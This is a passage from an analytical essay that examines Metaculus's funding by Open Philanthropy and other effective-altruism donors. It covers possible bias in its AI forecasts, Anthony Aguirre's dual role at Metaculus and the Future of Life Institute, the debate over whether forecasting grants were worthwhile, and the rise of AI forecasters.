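A funder could also change who takes part, perhaps without meaning to. As Metaculus points out, a crowd's errors cancel out only if its members don't all share the same bias. Metaculus advertises on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers already worry about AI. One post there, *Metaculus launches round 2 of the Chinese AI Chips Tournament*, invites people to forecast in support of research by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

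A small group can move the Community Prediction because recent forecasts get much more weight. Metaculus numbers the current forecasts from oldest to newest and gives forecast number n a weight proportional to e^√n. On a question with 900 forecasters, the newest 30 hold about 40% of the total weight. If all 30 chose a higher probability than everyone else, the Community Prediction would move from the middle of the older forecasts to roughly their 84th percentile.

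Nobody appears to have done this on purpose, and anyone who disagrees can join for free and move the number back. If the 30 newcomers were wrong, they would soon lose points on a question that resolves next month, but on a question about 2040 they could be wrong for years without losing any.

Resolving a question dishonestly would be harder to hide, because the criteria are public from the start and forecasters who lose points have a reason to complain. For the questions it considers most important, Metaculus can appoint a "Resolution Council", a person or group with authority to decide the outcome. A funder could in theory suggest a sympathetic member, but Metaculus has to name the council in the question's criteria.

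Metaculus bars its own staff and sponsors' staff from entering competitions. The ban doesn't explicitly cover organisations that give platform grants, so an Open Philanthropy employee could apparently enter a tournament that someone else sponsored. In its etiquette rules, Metaculus encourages forecasters who argue about a resolution to mention any points they stand to gain. It doesn't appear to have published a general conflict-of-interest policy that covers its funders or leaders.

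Metaculus chooses which forecasts to promote and what to put in its reports to clients. A headline with a single date for human-level AI doesn't show how widely forecasters disagree. The question pages show the spread as well as the median, but few people who see the date in a news article will check them.

### Could a funder end up hearing its own views?

If a funder that fears advanced AI pays for a forecasting platform, treats its AI forecasts as independent evidence and supports groups that cite them, it could mistake its own views for the judgement of an outside crowd. Only part of this process is documented.

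Concern about AI is one well-documented reason Open Philanthropy funded Metaculus, but there is less evidence that it relied on the forecasts. Tereick confirmed in February 2024 that Open Philanthropy had made past forecasting grants partly to inform its own decisions, but he didn't name a decision that depended on Metaculus. Open Philanthropy's grantmakers also made their own forecasts, and it notes that they typically scored these themselves.

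Open Philanthropy funds so much AI safety work that some of its grantees have surely cited Metaculus, but nobody seems to have traced which ones did or whether the citations helped them get money.

If the circle had pushed the forecasts towards the funder's fears, we would expect them to overestimate AI progress. Prieto found that forecasts in the tournament Open Philanthropy commissioned underestimated progress on benchmarks. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated AI every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, that year, and it did. This is decent evidence against a bias towards fast progress, but weak evidence on whether the forecasts exaggerate danger, because a crowd could underestimate progress on benchmarks and still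 be too alarmed about what powerful AI would do.

### Aguirre's two roles

Metaculus also has a link to AI advocacy that doesn't depend on grants. The Future of Life Institute's page *Anthony Aguirre* lists the Metaculus co-founder as the institute's president and chief executive. An undated profile on the OECD's AI policy site, also titled *Anthony Aguirre*, lists him as president of Metaculus as well. In a podcast interview with Filan (2025), Aguirre said he started Metaculus and the institute at the same time and intended Metaculus partly to serve the institute.

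The institute calls for a pause in the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. The case for a pause looks more urgent if AGI is close. Aguirre told Filan that whether Metaculus's AGI date is 2030 or 2035 makes "quite a big difference" to what people in AI safety think. He leads a campaign that an early date would help, and he has had a senior role at the company that publishes the date.

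However, Aguirre said Metaculus had been "surprisingly little" use to the institute and that its forecasts rarely differ much from what he already believes. That may be because he and the crowd are both well informed or because they share the same assumptions. Nobody can tell which yet on AGI, because the question hasn't resolved.

### A good record on the wrong questions

Metaculus's best defence against the charge of bias is that it publishes its scores, so anyone could see if its forecasters kept making the same kind of mistake about elections or epidemics. But a good record on those questions is weak evidence that its forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive are reliable.

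Part of the problem is sample size. If a forecaster says 70% for many events and only 60% of them happen, it takes about a hundred independent questions to be reasonably sure that the forecaster is overconfident and not just unlucky. Human-level AI will arrive only once, and asking a hundred related questions about AI doesn't help much, because they aren't independent. If progress suddenly stalls, most of the forecasts will miss in the same direction.

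Forecasters also have less reason to take care over a distant question. By default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast once 10% of the question's lifetime has passed without an update. On a 20-year question, a forecast can stay unchanged for two years, which is a long time in AI.

A commenter on Tereick's announcement objected that long-term forecasts are hard because there is no feedback. Nathan Young, who works in forecasting, replied that five-year forecasts get feedback in five years, and that Metaculus already has some idea of who is good at them. His point is fair, and the evidence improves every year. But if Alexander is right that AI is an exception to the usual rules of forecasting, people who were good at five-year questions on other subjects may not be good at questions about AI.

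### What happens when funders leave

Metaculus has outlasted two of its funders, the FTX Future Fund and the Forecasting Fund. The Forecasting Fund was a large source of money for the field, with $15.9 million of grants in 2025 according to a commenter on *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*. Marcus Abramovitch, who wrote the post, expects Coefficient Giving to make at least $5 million of forecasting grants a year in 2026 and 2027 through its other funds. If it gave only $5 million, that would be a drop of more than two thirds from the 2025 figure.

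The experience of QURI, the small software group, suggests that finding more donors may not solve the problem. QURI had at least four institutional funders, including Coefficient Giving and the Long-Term Future Fund, and several individual donors. Its founder, Ozzie Gooen, still found it hard to raise even well under $1 million a year. He thinks most funders in effective altruism now focus on other areas, such as technical AI safety and biological risks.

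Metaculus's known grantmakers all had close ties to effective altruism, and Open Philanthropy also gave money to the EA Infrastructure Fund. Four such funders offer much less security than four unrelated ones, because donors who share priorities tend to change them at about the same time.

QURI went into maintenance mode in 2026, partly because Gooen took a job in AI safety at Google DeepMind, which he judged more valuable than continuing at QURI. He also mentions a shortage of money for computing. QURI has no full-time staff left, but it can pay for servers, software updates and bookkeeping for at least four years.

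Metaculus would be harder to put on hold than a tool for estimating quantities, which people can keep using even if nobody works at the company that made it. A forecasting site needs staff to resolve its questions, and without them forecasters get no scores and have little reason to come back. Open source code would preserve the software, but someone would still have to resolve the questions.

Income from clients would make Metaculus less dependent on grants. The Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, earns most of its money from projects for organisations that want help with decisions, according to a member of its staff who commented on Abramovitch's post. In the 2024 debate, someone asked how much Metaculus earned from clients rather than grants. Will Aldred, who worked for Metaculus, didn't give a figure, but asked why forecasting organisations should want commercial clients at all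 and how this would help reduce catastrophic risks. Clients have their own priorities, and a company that pays for forecasts of its rivals' prices does nothing for the public unless the fee also supports the free site.

### Was the money well spent?

Abramovitch argues that it wasn't. He was the top forecaster on Manifold, a play-money betting site, for about a year and made tens of thousands of dollars on Polymarket, so he would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful. In his post, written soon after the Forecasting Fund closed, he estimates that effective altruists have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. Open Philanthropy's recorded awards to Metaculus come to about 12% of that.

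The estimate is rough. Abramovitch says he added up totals from Open Philanthropy's spreadsheets, and he promised a correction after the Swift Centre denied having received millions. His argument would hardly change if the true figure were $70 million. He thinks funders started with a tool they liked and then looked for problems it could solve. He says that after so much spending, they should be able to show decisions that forecasts improved, just as animal charities can point to hens no longer kept in cages. He suspects that forecasting survives because people in the movement enjoy it. He adds that if funders wanted answers, they would have spent most of the money on teams of forecasters or on important questions rather than on platforms.

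Josh Rosenberg, who heads the Forecasting Research Institute, replied at length and began by declaring his interest. He says the institute has informed AI companies' safety policies and advised senior US national security officials, but that he can't make most of the details public. He does give one example that outsiders can check. In a large forecasting tournament, the institute's forecasters expected AI to max out most existing benchmarks within a few years, and this helped prompt Open Philanthropy to invite proposals for better ones. (This may be the same call that led to Metaculus's grant for contests between people and language models.)

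Rosenberg mostly defends his own institute, but parts of his reply count against Metaculus. He says ordinary forecasting platforms don't attract the experts policymakers usually rely on, and that officials can't easily cite the platforms' forecasts in government reports. One forecaster at the Swift Centre likes Metaculus but thinks it has taken a lot of money and "not clearly changed much". Another commenter posts questions there to get answers but tends not to change their mind, because the questions attract too few forecasts.

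Eli Lifland, the commenter who hadn't enjoyed Metaculus's AI tournament, had already made this criticism on 8 March 2024. He wrote that the platforms Open Philanthropy had funded, including Metaculus, seemed "underwhelming on publicly observable impact per dollar". He allowed that they might have influenced decision-makers in private, but doubted it. Lifland worked on forecasting projects himself, and he later said he had probably overstated some of his points.

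Gooen disagreed. He thought Metaculus had been valuable to effective altruists, although a lot of what was on it wasn't useful. He compared forecasting to accounting, which rarely produces one big decision but keeps an organisation on course. Lifland answered that he would love Gooen to be right and that a good analysis could change his mind, but nobody in the thread produced one.

Tereick had already given Open Philanthropy's side on 29 February, partly in reply to similar complaints Abramovitch was making at the time. He said that forecasts informed the funder's own decisions and that Metaculus was more than a website, because it ran tournaments for outside sponsors and offered Pro Forecasters. He added that forecasting had accounted for only about 1% of Open Philanthropy's spending and didn't need to become a huge industry to justify that.

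The 2024 platform grant was about 0.4% of the roughly $650 million that Open Philanthropy directed that year. If Metaculus made the rest of that giving half a percent more effective, the grant paid for itself. But nobody could detect such a small improvement, so the same argument would justify almost any modest grant to a plausible project.

A documented case of a Metaculus forecast changing an organisation's decision would be better evidence, but there doesn't seem to be a clear one. The nearest case concerns individuals. Aguirre told Filan that Metaculus gave a much higher chance of war in Ukraine than most people expected, and that he thinks some people left the country because of it. If so, the forecast may have saved lives, but he gives no names or numbers. Metaculus also says its forecasters strengthened the CDC's flu forecasts, which is a real use but doesn't show that the agency did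 anything differently.

### Cheap forecasts from AI

Alexander reports that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. Until recently, he writes, a team of top human forecasters cost thousands of dollars and took weeks, while Metaculus and the prediction markets covered only a small range of questions of general interest. Now someone can ask an AI about the exact decision they face. Rosenberg expects they will also be able to give it confidential documents, which they could never post on a public site. So a funder that mainly wants probabilities has much less reason to pay for a crowd's forecasts.

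But the probabilities may never have been the most valuable part. Aguirre told Filan that once people have defined a question properly, it "barely ever matters" whether the answer is 70% or 80%. He found it more useful to work out what he needed to know and turn it into precise questions. Similarly, when a researcher at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, investigated a grant for forecasting at a security think tank, almost everyone the researcher spoke to saw good forecasts as a side effect of the process.

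AI forecasters make some of this work more useful, because someone has to write questions and check the outcomes to learn which systems deserve trust, especially where they are weak. Alexander's two examples of weak areas are AI progress and conditional questions, such as how a new law would affect crime if it passed. The Forecasting Research Institute had found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions. In a comment on *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, Lifland agrees that crowd forecasting has a poor record so far, but thinks it could become quite useful for AI as AGI gets closer and the important questions become more concrete.

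This may be a case for a smaller Metaculus. The Swift Centre commenter who corrected Abramovitch would support spending "hundreds of thousands" of dollars to maintain platforms like Metaculus as a public good. $500,000 would pay for five people at $91,000 per full-time job, the rate implied by the EA Infrastructure Fund's grants. They could probably maintain a good set of questions, particularly if they used AI to help draft them, but couldn't rewrite the software every two years.

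Human forecasts are also becoming harder to distinguish from AI forecasts. Metaculus normally leaves bots out of the Community Prediction, but the people it counts may use AI tools. If most of them consult the same few models, they will make the same mistakes, which won't cancel out when Metaculus combines their forecasts. On questions about AI, the companies that train the models could then influence the Community Prediction more than Open Philanthropy probably ever did.
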